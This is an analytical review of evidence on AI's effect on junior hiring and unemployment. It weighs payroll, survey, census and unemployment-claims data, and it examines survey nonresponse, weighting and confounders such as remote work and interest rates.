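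The timing makes this plausible. Before 2023, about 30 firms a month posted their first ad for an integrator, and the monthly number peaked that year at 456. Fewer than a fifth of the adopters could have posted one by the end of March 2023, by which time junior employment had already begun to fall. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to take over junior work, but say their data can't test this directly.

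A second method gives better evidence by following each firm from the date of its first ad. Junior employment does not decline relative to other firms before the first ad. It starts to fall about two quarters afterward and is 8% lower after eight quarters. But the data end in early 2025, so the eight-quarter figure can include only firms that had advertised by early 2023.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also argue that the end of a hiring boom can't explain the fall, because junior employment at adopters grew in line with other firms from 2015 to 2022. Their results by occupation leave more room for that explanation. They measure the gap between junior jobs with high and low exposure to AI at adopters, and compare it with the same gap at other firms. By this measure, the highly exposed jobs gained about 14 log points between early 2018 and late 2022, then lost about half of that by early 2025. This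 could be a boom partly unwinding. But senior jobs with high exposure kept gaining, so the boom would have to have ended only for juniors.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider it promising to compare firms that adopt AI with other firms, but they list similar problems, including firms that act before they adopt. Results also depend on whether a study measures exposure or adoption. In Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), employment grows more slowly in the most exposed occupations, but grouping employers by whether they have adopted AI gives a different result.

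### The remote-work explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that remote work explains much of what looks like an effect of AI on junior hiring. When a team works from home, beginners learn more slowly and supervising them takes more of their senior colleagues' time, so firms prefer to hire experienced people. Remote work is also most common in occupations with high exposure to AI. Across 683 occupations, the 2023 ratings of AI exposure have a rank correlation of 0.77 with the share of job ads that offered remote work in 2021 and 2022.

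Lambert and Schindler use Revelio's records of 243 million new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They estimate how much more the junior share of hires fell after 2022 in occupations one standard deviation more exposed to AI or to remote work, first for each kind of exposure alone and then for both together.

| Change in the junior share of hires, in percentage points | Alone | Together |
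|---|---|---|
| AI exposure, by state and occupation | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Remote work, by state and occupation | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| AI exposure, by firm and occupation | −1.59 | −0.45 |
| Remote work, by firm and occupation | −1.88 | −1.57 |

The AI estimate shrinks because the estimate without remote work combines two effects:

AI estimate alone ≈ AI estimate with remote work + *d* × remote-work estimate

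Here *d* is how much remote-work exposure rises when AI exposure rises by one standard deviation, about 0.71 in their data. For the first pair of rows, the formula gives −0.41 + 0.71 × (−1.42), or −1.42, close to the −1.34 they found. About 1 point of the apparent AI effect is therefore due to remote work, if the regression separates the two effects correctly. The remaining −0.41 has a standard error of 0.36, so an AI effect of up to about −1.1 is still possible.

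The junior share of hires fell at about the same time in all four countries, which Lambert and Schindler take as a sign of a common cause. Late updates to profiles on a website that people use in all four countries could produce the same pattern. But their comparison by state and month removes any delay that is the same for every occupation. They also get a similar result from Lightcast's job ads, which don't depend on profiles. Including remote work changes the estimated effect of AI exposure on the share of ads asking for three years' experience or less from −0.56 to +0.27.

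The two exposures aren't measured equally well, however. The remote-work figure comes from what employers offered, while the AI score is a language model's judgement of what AI could do. When two causes overlap, a regression tends to attribute their effects to the one that is measured better. Lambert and Schindler simulated this and found that the random noise in the AI score would have to be implausibly large to account for their result. In the simulations based on job ads, no amount of noise they tried made the regression attribute an effect of AI to remote work.

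The measurement error in the AI scores may not be random. When Lambert and Schindler used three AI scores to correct one another, the implied reliability of the scores ranged from −11 to +5, although reliability has to lie between 0 and 1. The estimates also depend on how remote work is measured. With an index of whether a job can be done from home, the firm-level estimates for AI and remote work were practically equal, at −1.23 and −1.22. Lambert and Schindler say their evidence doesn't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market.

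Brynjolfsson and colleagues reached a different result with payroll records, although some of their remote-work data came from Lambert and Schindler. Most of the employment gap between young workers in more and less exposed occupations remained when they controlled for remote work. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues count employed young people, while Lambert and Schindler calculate the junior share of new hires. A firm that halved its hiring at every level would soon employ fewer young people, but the junior share of its hires wouldn't change.

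The two studies also define junior workers differently, Brynjolfsson and colleagues by age and Lambert and Schindler by the seniority of the job. A 45-year-old who starts as a receptionist is junior in the profile data but not in the payroll data. Lambert and Schindler's definition is very broad, covering about two-thirds of US hires in their data in 2019. Remote work may have reduced hiring into low-ranking jobs at all ages, while AI may have mainly reduced hiring of people in their early twenties. Revelio already uses workers' ages to estimate seniority, so researchers could check this by repeating Lambert and Schindler's test on hires aged 22 to 25.

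## Unemployment figures from household surveys

When employers hire fewer beginners, the people they turn away may take another kind of job, keep looking, or give up. Payroll records and career profiles mostly cover people who have jobs, so they distinguish these outcomes poorly. The Current Population Survey (CPS) distinguishes them better because its interviewers ask people without work whether they have looked for a job.

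The official unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which is everyone who has a job or counts as unemployed. A person without work generally counts as unemployed only if they have searched actively in the previous four weeks. The rate can therefore fall because people stop searching. If 190 graduates have jobs and 10 are searching, the rate is 5%. If four of the ten stop searching, the rate drops to 6 out of 196, or 3.1%, although nobody has found work.

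### Fewer households answer

The Census Bureau conducts the Current Population Survey for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Interviewers usually make the first contact in person and mostly telephone after that. A household is in the sample for four months, out for eight and back in for four. Three-quarters of one month's households are therefore due for another interview the next month, which lets researchers follow the same people in and out of work. But the sample consists of addresses, so interviewers don't follow anyone who moves away.

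Participation is voluntary, and fewer households now respond. In *More than Missing Data*, Miller and Pitts find that the response rate fell by 1.14 percentage points per year from 2013 until the pandemic, and by more than 2 points per year between September 2020 and autumn 2025.

| Date | CPS response rate |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 90% |
| February 2020 | 82% |
| June 2020 | 64.9% |
| September 2020 | 79% |
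| September 2025 | 69% |
| November 2025 | 64.0% |
| February 2026 | about 66% |

Response rates hit their 2020 low while the Census Bureau had suspended home visits. The later decline has no such simple cause. BLS's *CPS Response Rates* attributes nonresponse mainly to worries about privacy, trouble making contact, and people being unavailable when an interviewer reaches them.

The record low in November 2025 followed a government shutdown that lasted from 1 October to 12 November. The Census Bureau did not collect October data during the shutdown or afterward. According to Rodgers's *A Missing Piece*, this is the only gap in the public monthly series since it began in January 1976.

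October's interviews did not take place, but households kept moving through the survey's rotation as if they had. As a result, a quarter of November's households were new to the survey, twice the usual share. New households are the hardest to persuade to take part. The Census Bureau normally sends them a letter before the first interview, but Miller and Pitts report that it sent no letters before the November survey.

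The gap also affected the weights that turn answers into national estimates. BLS normally improves each month's figures by using the change since the previous month among households in both samples. In November it had to use the change since September, and only half the households were in both samples. BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* reports that the standard error of the change in the unemployment rate grew by a factor of 1.04 because of low response, 1.06 because of the weights and 1.12 because the comparison covered two months, for a combined factor of 1.23. A change in the unemployment rate had to reach 0.26 percentage points to be statistically significant at the 90% level, up from 0.21 in September.

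The weighting problem had largely disappeared by December, but response rates may take longer to recover. Miller and Pitts found that households that joined after the shutdown responded at lower rates than the earlier trend implied in 12 of the 13 groups they could observe. The overall response rate was back on trend by February 2026 only because households that joined before the shutdown were responding unusually well. The last of those households will leave the sample by January 2027, and the overall rate could then fall below the earlier trend.

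### When missing answers bias the rate

A low response rate doesn't bias an estimate by itself. Suppose 65% of the labour force responds and 8% of those people are unemployed, while 10% of the people who don't respond are unemployed. The true rate is then

0.65 × 8% + 0.35 × 10% = 5.2% + 3.5% = 8.7%

and the survey shows 8%. The error, called nonresponse bias, is

measured rate − true rate = (1 − response rate) × (rate among respondents − rate among nonrespondents)

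or 0.35 × (8 − 10) = −0.7 points. With a 90% response rate and the same two groups, it would be only −0.2. A fall in response from 90% to 65% could therefore hide half a point of unemployment. But if nonrespondents were unemployed just as often as respondents, the bias would be zero at any response rate. For this reason BLS warns that response rates are a poor guide to nonresponse bias.

BLS weights the answers so that the sample matches the population by characteristics such as age, race and place. If too few 23-year-olds respond, each one who does counts for more. But if unemployed 23-year-olds respond less often than employed ones, weighting can't fix the problem, because the respondents who get extra weight include too many employed people.

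A comparison of more and less exposed workers can be accurate even when the unemployment figures have a large bias. In the invented figures below, unemployment rises by 2 points in exposed occupations and by half a point in the others, a true difference of 1.5 points.

| Unemployment rate | 2022 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, true | 4.0% | 6.0% | +2.0 |
| Less exposed, true | 5.0% | 5.5% | +0.5 |
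| Exposed, measured 0.7 points too low in both years | 3.3% | 5.3% | +2.0 |
| Less exposed, measured 0.7 points too low in both years | 4.3% | 4.8% | +0.5 |
| Exposed, measured 0.7 points too low in 2022 and 1.2 in 2026 | 3.3% | 4.8% | +1.5 |

When the bias is the same in both years, it cancels out and the measured difference is still 1.5 points. This holds even if the bias is 2 points in one group and zero in the other, as long as neither changes. In the last row, the bias in the exposed group grows by half a point, and the measured difference shrinks to 1 point. The bias therefore distorts a difference-in-differences estimate only when it changes by different amounts in the two groups.

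Some change of this kind is likely if the bias is proportional to unemployment. In the example with rates of 8% and 10%, the survey misses about 8% of the true rate (0.7 of 8.7 points). If nonrespondents were always a quarter more likely to be unemployed than respondents, the survey would also miss about 8% of any rise, so an effect of 1.5 points would be measured as 1.4, a minor error. A larger error would require something specific to exposed workers, such as unemployed programmers becoming much less willing than unemployed plumbers to talk to interviewers.

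### Who goes missing

Many households answer in some months and not in others, which lets researchers learn something about nonrespondents. Using data for 1998 to 2019, Bernhardt, Munro and Wolcott (2022) found in *How Does the Dramatic Rise of CPS Nonresponse Impact Labor Market Indicators?* that such households accounted for roughly two-thirds of nonresponse. They looked up what these people had been doing in the months when they answered.

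Among people who answered the first interview but missed the second, 66.4% were employed and 4.0% unemployed at the first interview, compared with 61.2% and 3.5% of those who answered both. The people who dropped out were therefore more likely to be in the labour force, but their unemployment rate was only slightly higher, at 5.7% against 5.3%. People who missed the first interview and answered the second had a lower unemployment rate than those who answered both, at 4.8% against 5.2%.

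These small differences in opposite directions help explain why Bernhardt and colleagues estimate that rising nonresponse made labour force participation look too low but hardly affected the unemployment rate. Even after BLS's weighting, nonresponse accounted for a tenth of the reported fall in participation between 2000 and 2020.

Cai and Baker (2021), in *Masking Real Unemployment*, estimate that the survey understated unemployment by an average of 0.7 percentage points from 2003 to 2019, and that the understatement tended to grow from 2015. For Black men aged 16 to 34, it was about 3.3 points (3.6 for those under 25 and 3.0 for those aged 25 to 34).

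Cai and Baker find that people outside the labour force are more likely to miss the next interview, while Bernhardt and colleagues find that they are less likely to. Age probably explains much of this difference. Cai and Baker excluded everyone aged 55 or over, whereas Bernhardt and colleagues included them, and retired people are outside the labour force and easy to find at home. Cai and Baker's sample is therefore more relevant to research on workers in their twenties.

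Cai and Baker's estimate relies on a bigger assumption, though. They had an earlier answer for only about a third of the people the survey missed, and they assumed that the other two-thirds, many of whom never answered at all, were like that third after adjusting for race, sex and age. The true bias could be larger or smaller than their estimate.

Neither study covers the period when AI could have affected jobs. *Federal Statistics* (2026) is a research review by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The studies it reviewed found only limited bias in the unemployment rate, but none tested for bias since 2021. The list of bias analyses that the Bureau of Labor Statistics updated in October 2026 has no entry later than January 2024.

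No published study appears to have tested whether nonresponse varies with exposure to AI. The test wouldn't be hard for people who answer at least once, because Cai and Baker's regression already predicts who will miss the next interview from their employment status and broad type of occupation. A researcher could replace the occupation types with exposure quintiles and check whether people who had lost exposed jobs became more likely to miss interviews after 2022. There's no particular reason to think that this bias has changed the gap between exposed and other workers, but no evidence rules it out.

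### The margin of error in a small group

Random error is a separate problem, and it's much easier to calculate. Suppose the survey reaches 600 young graduates in the labour force in one month and 6% of them, or 36 people, are unemployed. The standard error is

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 600) = 0.0097

or just under 1 percentage point. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 1.9 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4.1% to 7.9%. Six more unemployed people in the sample would raise the rate by a whole point. The formula also treats the 600 as a simple random sample. The CPS selects households in geographical clusters and weights them unequally, so the real margin is usually wider.

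Comparisons between groups have larger margins of error than estimates for a single group. With 600 people in each group, the margin is 2.7 points for the difference between two groups and 3.8 points for a difference-in-differences estimate, which compares four. According to Stanford's Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. A researcher comparing two single months with 600 graduates in each couldn't distinguish even a rise this large from chance.

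Researchers can reduce sampling noise by combining months, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* does with 12 months of data. The gain is limited because many of the same people answer in several months, and combining months does not reduce nonresponse bias.

Falling response rates have made the estimates noisier. Because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a drop in response from 90% to 65% widens it by about 18%. The sample is also no bigger than in 1981. According to BLS's *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026), each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from 2,100 twenty years ago, and fewer than 50 answers could move the national unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. In April 2025, BLS relaxed its precision standard, so the smallest monthly change in the national rate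 that must be statistically significant is now 0.3 points instead of 0.2.

Small movements in the headline unemployment rate are weak evidence of the effect of AI or anything else. In November 2026 the rate fell by 0.11 percentage points to 4.03% (Berger, 2026, *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*). That is about half the change that BLS needed in September 2025 to call a monthly movement statistically significant.

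### Job seekers without an occupation

To measure whether unemployment has risen in exposed occupations, a researcher has to assign unemployed people to occupations. The CPS records the last job they held. People who have never had a job have no occupation code, so they have no exposure score and are left out of the comparison. If AI mainly reduces the hiring of beginners, these are some of the people it is most likely to affect.

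People whose only jobs were held while they were students can cause an even larger error. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 young people in the labour force, one in exposed occupations and one in other occupations, each with 60 unemployed. Employers then hire 50 fewer graduates for exposed jobs, and the 50 who miss out all keep looking for work. Twenty of them have never worked, and thirty last worked in a café or a shop.

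| Group in the survey | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 60 of 1,000 unemployed (6.0%) | 60 of 950 unemployed (6.3%) |
| Less exposed occupations | 60 of 1,000 unemployed (6.0%) | 90 of 1,030 unemployed (8.7%) |
| No occupation | – | 20 unemployed |
| Everyone | 120 of 2,000 unemployed (6.0%) | 170 of 2,000 unemployed (8.5%) |

Although all the harm comes from the exposed occupations, unemployment rises by 0.3 points there and by 2.7 points in the others. A difference-in-differences estimate would make exposure to AI appear to have protected young people from unemployment.

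The example is extreme, but hiring data suggest that the mechanism matters. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026) finds a link between exposure and falling employment only for younger workers, and traces it to fewer people moving into jobs from outside the labour force rather than to layoffs. Many of those people would be new graduates, who would never be counted as unemployed in an exposed occupation if they failed to find a first job there.

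One solution is to group people by characteristics they have before they start work, such as age and education. This includes every graduate looking for a job, whatever their last one was. But it also combines would-be programmers with would-be nurses, which dilutes any effect on exposed jobs. If 40% of graduates were heading for exposed occupations and only their unemployment rate rose, by 2 points, the rate for all graduates would rise by 0.8 points.

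### Two studies of the same survey

Two papers from autumn 2026 grouped people in the CPS differently. Fairlie and Wu grouped them by age and education and found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates. Kaymak grouped them by occupation and found a larger rise in unemployment where exposure to AI is higher.

| | Fairlie and Wu | Kaymak |
|---|---|---|
| Main group | Ages 22 to 25, with a bachelor's degree as their highest and no longer studying | People from more exposed occupations, especially the young |
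| Comparison group | Older graduates, and young people without degrees | People from less exposed occupations |
| Period | June to August 2026 against the previous four summers | Since late 2022 |
| People who have never worked | Included | No occupation to compare |

Fairlie and Wu chose the summer because that's when new graduates start looking for work. In earlier years, the unemployment rate of young graduates was nearly 2 percentage points higher from June through August than in the rest of the year. Comparing August 2026 with the previous February would therefore show a large rise even if nothing had changed.

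Their wider measure also counts the "sidelined unemployed", people who say they want a job but aren't actively looking. Including them raises the rate for recent graduates by nearly 2 percentage points, but the wider rate shows no significant increase in summer 2026 either. So it's unlikely that the official rate misses a spike in unemployment only because young people stopped looking for work.

Fairlie and Wu found no relative rise in unemployment among young graduates, and their choice of comparison groups doesn't obviously explain this. If AI had also hurt older graduates, comparing young graduates with them would understate the damage. Comparing young graduates with young people without degrees could have the opposite effect. InContext's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?* attributes the narrowing unemployment gap between these two groups mainly to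 a long-term shift in how many non-graduates take part in the labour force. If non-graduates who can't find work are leaving the labour force, their unemployment rate falls and graduates look worse by comparison, which would make a relative rise for graduates easier to find.

The choice of comparison years matters more. Three of the four earlier summers came after ChatGPT's release, so if graduate unemployment had been climbing steadily since 2023, those summers would already include part of the rise. At the pace of SIEPR's figure, 1.6 points in three years or about 0.53 a year, summer 2026 would be exactly on trend but only 1.3 points above the average of the previous four summers.

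A difference of that size is hard to detect. With 600 graduates a month, three summer months would include about 900 different people, because most households are interviewed more than once. Depending on how much information the repeat interviews add, the margin of error for the comparison with four earlier summers would be roughly 1.2 to 1.7 points. With twice as many graduates, it would be about 0.9 to 1.2 points. Fairlie and Wu's result is good evidence against a jump of several points in 2026, but much weaker evidence against a gradual rise of a point or so.

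The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes an unemployment rate for recent graduates that uses yet another definition, people aged 22 to 27 with a bachelor's degree or higher. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that this rate was 5.7% in June 2026, compared with 4.1% for all workers. The 1.6-point gap shows that recent graduates were more likely to be unemployed than workers overall, but a gap at one date can't show whether AI has widened it.

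Kaymak's result concerns the flow of people through unemployment. If a share *s* of employed people lose or leave their jobs each month and a share *f* of unemployed people find one, the unemployment rate settles at about

s / (s + f)

If 1% of workers lose their jobs each month and 30% of unemployed people find one, the unemployment rate settles at 1/31, or 3.2%. If the share finding a job falls to 25%, the rate rises to 1/26, or 3.8%, and the average search lasts four months instead of three and a third, even though workers lose their jobs at the same rate as before. Kaymak finds this pattern in occupations exposed to AI. It agrees with the payroll evidence that young workers' employment fell because firms hired fewer of them.

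The CPS's practice of coding unemployed people by their last job probably doesn't create this finding. Graduates who have only worked in cafés or shops raise measured unemployment in less exposed occupations, which would make the gap Kaymak reports too small among young people.

Missing interviews are a more serious concern, because measuring a job-finding rate requires interviewing the same person twice. Someone who takes a job in another city moves out of the sampled address, and the survey never records the new job. If professionals are more likely than cleaners to move for work, the survey understates how quickly AI-exposed workers find jobs. A constant error would cancel out in comparisons over time, but remote work may have changed how often professionals have to move. The survey also has no data for October 2025, so researchers can't match workers from September to October or from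 October to November.

Job searches have lengthened in less exposed occupations too. In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) find that job-finding rates fell more for exposed workers. But in *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), they calculate that less exposed workers account for about half of the overall fall since mid-2023, and call AI exposure "an important but not dominant factor". Rates fell most among people with stable work histories in highly exposed occupations, but this group is too small to explain the national trend.

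The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) reports that long-term unemployment makes up a larger share of unemployment than before the pandemic in most age and education groups. Graduates are still less likely than others to be among the long-term unemployed, but that advantage is shrinking.

The two CPS studies can therefore both be right. Experienced workers from exposed occupations may be taking longer to find jobs, while the unemployment rate for all recent graduates has risen too gradually to be noticeable in one summer. Both could also be right if AI has had little effect, because a general slowdown in white-collar hiring would lengthen job searches in exposed occupations. Kaymak's comparison starts in late 2022, when postings for those occupations were already falling.

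### Britain's Labour Force Survey

Nonresponse has been worse in Britain, where the ONS runs the Labour Force Survey, the equivalent of the CPS. Shaping Tomorrow's *After the Survey* (2026) reports ONS figures from April 2026, which show that responses fell from 84,062 at the end of 2019 to a low of 44,238 in the third quarter of 2023, then rose to 77,927 in the last quarter of 2025.

Survey responses fell from about 84,000 to 44,000, or by 47%, in under four years. That drop alone would widen a margin of error by 38%. Any British study that compares unemployment before and after ChatGPT's release has to use data from the worst part of this period.

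By the end of 2025 the number of responses was only 7% below its 2019 level, which would make the margin of error about 4% wider. The recovery in responses reduced noise but may not have reduced bias, because a statistical office can get more responses by contacting more addresses even if the share of people who agree to answer stays low.

The ONS still labels the survey's results "official statistics in development". It recommends reading them alongside payroll tax records and the count of people claiming unemployment-related benefits. It aims to switch its headline figures to a redesigned survey in 2027.

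In the United States, BLS and the Census Bureau plan to let households answer the CPS online. They had hoped to start in 2027, but officials told GAO that a shortage of funds may delay it. People may answer questions about looking for work differently online than when an interviewer asks them. To measure any difference, BLS proposes running a second survey of 45,000 households a month alongside the existing one for about 18 months.

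Researchers who study AI's effect on jobs would need the results of that test separately for exposed and less exposed occupations. People with desk jobs may switch to an online form sooner than people who work on building sites or in kitchens. If so, any effect of the form on their answers would fall mostly on exposed occupations and would look just like a change in unemployment in those occupations.

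## Where the data sources agree and disagree

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the data by repeating their comparison of young workers using the ACS, which samples the whole country and not just one payroll company's clients. They used the same GPT-4 scores, crosswalk and exposure quintiles for both datasets, so an error in the scores can't explain why the results differ.

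Between 2022 and 2024, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was 13.2 percentage points lower in the quintile most exposed to AI than in the least exposed, according to the ADP sample. In the ACS, it was 2.2 points lower. Sampling error in the ACS can't account for the difference, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.5 points lower to 1.1 points higher. The comparison stops at 2024, the latest ACS year available for it. In the ADP payroll records, the gap has since widened to about 20.5 points.

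The two sources also cover different workers, but this makes little difference. Dropping the armed forces, unpaid family workers, the self-employed and part-timers from the ACS to match the payroll sample only moved the ACS gap from −0.022 to −0.019.

### Where the gap appears

The next step was to split both datasets into five sectors. The shares are each sector's part of employment at ages 22 to 25.

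| Sector | Share, ADP | Share, ACS | Gap, ADP | Gap, ACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | 34.0% | 21.5% | −0.231 | −0.213 |
| Goods production | 22.9% | 19.5% | −0.037 | +0.057 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 18.1% | 20.8% | −0.109 | −0.049 |
| Education, health and public administration | 15.5% | 24.4% | −0.074 | +0.245 |
| Leisure and other services | 9.6% | 13.7% | −0.080 | −0.015 |

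The ACS and payroll estimates nearly match in professional, information and financial services. But the ACS interval for that sector runs from −0.353 to −0.072, so a payroll gap half as large would also have fallen within it. Both sources still show a substantial gap in this sector, which employs many of the analysts and programmers at the centre of the debate.

In education, health and public administration, the payroll records and the ACS give opposite results, mainly because they differ on the *least* exposed jobs, such as home health aides. Employment of young workers in those jobs grew 15% in the payroll records and fell 12% in the ACS.

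Weighting each sector by its share of young employment gives a rough breakdown of the overall discrepancy. Education, health and public administration accounts for a little under half. About a fifth comes from the mix of sectors, because the payroll sample has many more young workers in professional and financial services, where the gap is widest.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that young people who no longer find exposed jobs at ADP's clients may be finding them at other employers. Those people would appear in the ACS but not in the payroll sample. If they were mostly joining start-ups, the two sources should differ most in technology and professional services, but those are the sectors where they agree.

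### Population controls

Part of the disagreement comes from a change in the ACS weights. Each respondent's weight is the number of people they represent, and the Census Bureau sets the weights to add up to official population totals, called population controls. For the 2024 survey, the Bureau changed how it estimates net international migration, which changed the totals and therefore the weights.

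The change showed up most among non-householders, people who don't own or rent their home in their own name, such as adults living with their parents. Non-householders make up 73% of young workers in the least exposed quintile and 62% in the most exposed. The average weight of young workers also fell more in less exposed jobs than in more exposed ones between 2022 and 2024.

Changes in survey weights can hide a job loss. Suppose the survey reaches 1,000 young workers in exposed jobs and 1,000 in less exposed jobs in both 2022 and 2024. Each worker has a weight of 100 in 2022, but in 2024 the weight is 97 in the exposed group and 92 in the other. The estimated number of workers then falls by 3% in exposed jobs and by 8% in the rest. Exposed jobs seem to have gained 5 points relative to the others, although the survey reached the same number of people in each group as before. If exposed jobs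 had really lost 5 points relative to the others, the published totals would show both groups falling by about the same percentage.

Rates are safer to compare than totals. If 1,000 of the 1,250 people in a group have jobs, the employment rate is 80% whether each person has a weight of 100 or 92, because the weight cancels out. For this reason the Census Bureau advises users to compare percentages, means and medians across these years instead of totals. But this advice doesn't help with the payroll comparison, which is about totals. Switching to each quintile's *share* of young employment wouldn't help either, because the weights changed by different amounts in different quintiles, which would change the shares.

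Brynjolfsson and colleagues also counted respondents without weights. The ACS gap then came out at −0.047 instead of −0.022. In the sample matched to ADP's, it was −0.042 instead of −0.019. Dropping the weights also turned a 12% fall in the least exposed jobs in education, health and public administration into a 5% rise, and narrowed the gap there from +0.245 to +0.112.

Raw counts depend on how many households the Bureau contacts and how many answer, and they ignore real changes in the population. They show that the weights matter, but −0.047 isn't a better estimate of what happened. Even if it were, it would close only about a fifth of the gap between the two sources.

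That leaves a payroll gap three to six times as large as the ACS gap, in the same direction. The true national gap up to 2024 is probably well below the payroll gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the size of the divergence appears specific to their sample and warn against extrapolating it to the economy.

### Wage records from employers

Government records offer a further check that doesn't depend on who buys payroll services or answers a survey. Employers report each employee's earnings to a state agency every quarter. The states pass these records to the Census Bureau, which links workers to employers by Social Security number. The results come out after four to six months and include each worker's industry but not their occupation, according to *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026).

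*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) used tabulations of these records to compare combinations of industry and state. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by a regression-adjusted 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. The decline came mainly from a drop in hiring. The pattern held across most sectors, so it isn't limited to technology firms.

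Tucker also reports that the *rate* of hiring had largely recovered by early 2025. This is mostly because hires were being divided by a smaller number of young workers. If an industry has 1,000 young workers and hires 200 a quarter, its hiring rate is 20%. If it later has 880 young workers and hires 176, the rate is 20% again, though it is hiring 12% fewer people.

These results agree with the payroll study on the age group, the direction and the importance of hiring. They are less informative about which jobs disappeared, because a bank's young analysts and its young security guards are in the same industry, and a fall in the number of either would count as a loss in an exposed industry.

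Tucker's event studies show an immediate fall in hiring after ChatGPT's release, and hiring to replace people who left dropped abruptly compared with hiring of older workers in the same industries. Neither remote work nor a pandemic boom that was already fading would explain a sudden drop at that moment. AI would explain it only if firms acted on what they expected it to do, because few of them had usable tools before the middle of 2023. A stricter comparison that adds older workers as a control group also gave some evidence that trends in employment, hiring and departures had shifted around the start of the pandemic.

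### Unemployment-insurance claims

Claims for unemployment benefits come from another set of records, and two research teams have used them in different ways. *Initial* claims count people who have just applied, so they follow layoffs. *Continuing* claims count everyone still drawing benefits, so they also rise when people take longer to find work. If 1,000 people apply each month and stay on benefits for three months, there are 3,000 continuing claimants. If they stay for four months instead, there are 4,000, with no extra layoffs.

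Frank and colleagues used continuing unemployment claims from January 2015 to October 2025. States report these claims to the Labor Department by broad occupational group. Dividing them by the number of people employed in each group gives a monthly risk of being on unemployment benefits. This risk has usually been 20% to 80% lower for workers in groups highly exposed to AI than for those in groups with little exposure. The gap shrank quickly from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. The risk for the most exposed groups rose before ChatGPT came out and levelled off afterwards.

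The data cover only 22 groups, which limits what they can show. Each group's exposure is an unweighted average across its detailed occupations, so actuaries in the computer and mathematical group count as much as the far more numerous software developers. Claims in every exposure quintile had fallen to an unusual low in early 2022, so some of the rise since then may be a return to normal.

Recent graduates often can't claim unemployment benefits, so Frank and colleagues also looked at 10.6 million career profiles. For each graduating class, they compared its share of new jobs in highly exposed occupations with its share of all new jobs. If the class of 2022 started 10% of all jobs in a month but only 8% of the highly exposed ones, it would score 100 × (8 − 10) / 10, or −20. The classes of 2021 and 2022 scored lower than the classes of 2013 to 2020, and the gap appeared before ChatGPT's release.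 These classes were also short of well-paid jobs in general, which suggests that new graduates faced a broad problem more than one specific to exposed work.

When only jobs that started within 12 months of graduation are counted, the class of 2023 found exposed jobs faster than other jobs, by about the same margin as the classes of 2017 to 2019. A first look at the same profiles had suggested that graduates of 2023 and 2024 who went into exposed jobs searched longer than their classmates, the reverse of earlier years. The job data end in December 2024, so the newest classes were observed for less time than the older ones, and this difference, not ChatGPT, produced the reversal.

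### How much interest rates explain

Frank and colleagues then tested whether exposed occupations simply respond more to interest rates. Exposure has a large and highly significant effect after ChatGPT's release when their model leaves out this possibility, but the effect is no longer significant when the model includes it. Interest rates then account for most of the narrowing.

This test can't fully separate the effect of interest rates from that of ChatGPT. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022 and kept them high for most of the next three years, so the period of high rates nearly coincides with the period since ChatGPT's release. The evidence for separating the two effects comes mainly from the eight months between the first rate increase and the release, and from the rate cuts since September 2024. The test is therefore good evidence that the deterioration started early,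 but weaker evidence that interest rates caused it.

Other sources show a smaller role for interest rates. Tucker estimates that monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young workers' employment through mid-2025. In the payroll records, controlling for an occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the estimates.

These three answers may be compatible because they concern different groups. Frank and colleagues study benefit claimants of all ages, whereas the other two estimates cover people in their early twenties who are in work. Higher interest rates could have put many experienced office workers on benefits while explaining little of the fall in hiring of beginners.

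### Claims in California

California has the most up-to-date claims data. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) matched initial claims to exposure scores using the occupation each applicant picks from a menu. Statewide, they found no surge in claims from highly exposed occupations through May 2026. These occupations produced 30.3% of claims in 2023 to 2025, up from 27.8% in 2017 to 2019, but the increase isn't statistically significant.

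They did find increases in particular groups. Among people with a bachelor's degree who had worked in highly exposed occupations, monthly claims rose from roughly 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from highly exposed jobs also rose by more than half in the San Francisco Bay Area. But the average exposure of Bay Area claimants began rising several months before ChatGPT's release, as it did nationally.

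Because these are counts of claims rather than rates, they would rise if the number of graduates in exposed jobs grew over the period, even if each worker's risk of losing a job stayed the same. Dividing by employment, as Frank and colleagues do, would fix this, but it requires a reliable employment figure for each group of workers.

The California team also tested whether layoffs caused by AI would show up in the data. They looked at claims around the layoff dates at six large employers that had publicly blamed AI for mass layoffs. Weekly claims jumped from about 100, with most of the increase among highly exposed workers, and roughly 58% of the people laid off filed within ten weeks.

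So claims do pick up mass layoffs. The evidence that AI caused these layoffs comes from the employers' own statements, and Brookings points out that a chief executive can be prouder of blaming AI than of admitting to having hired too many people.

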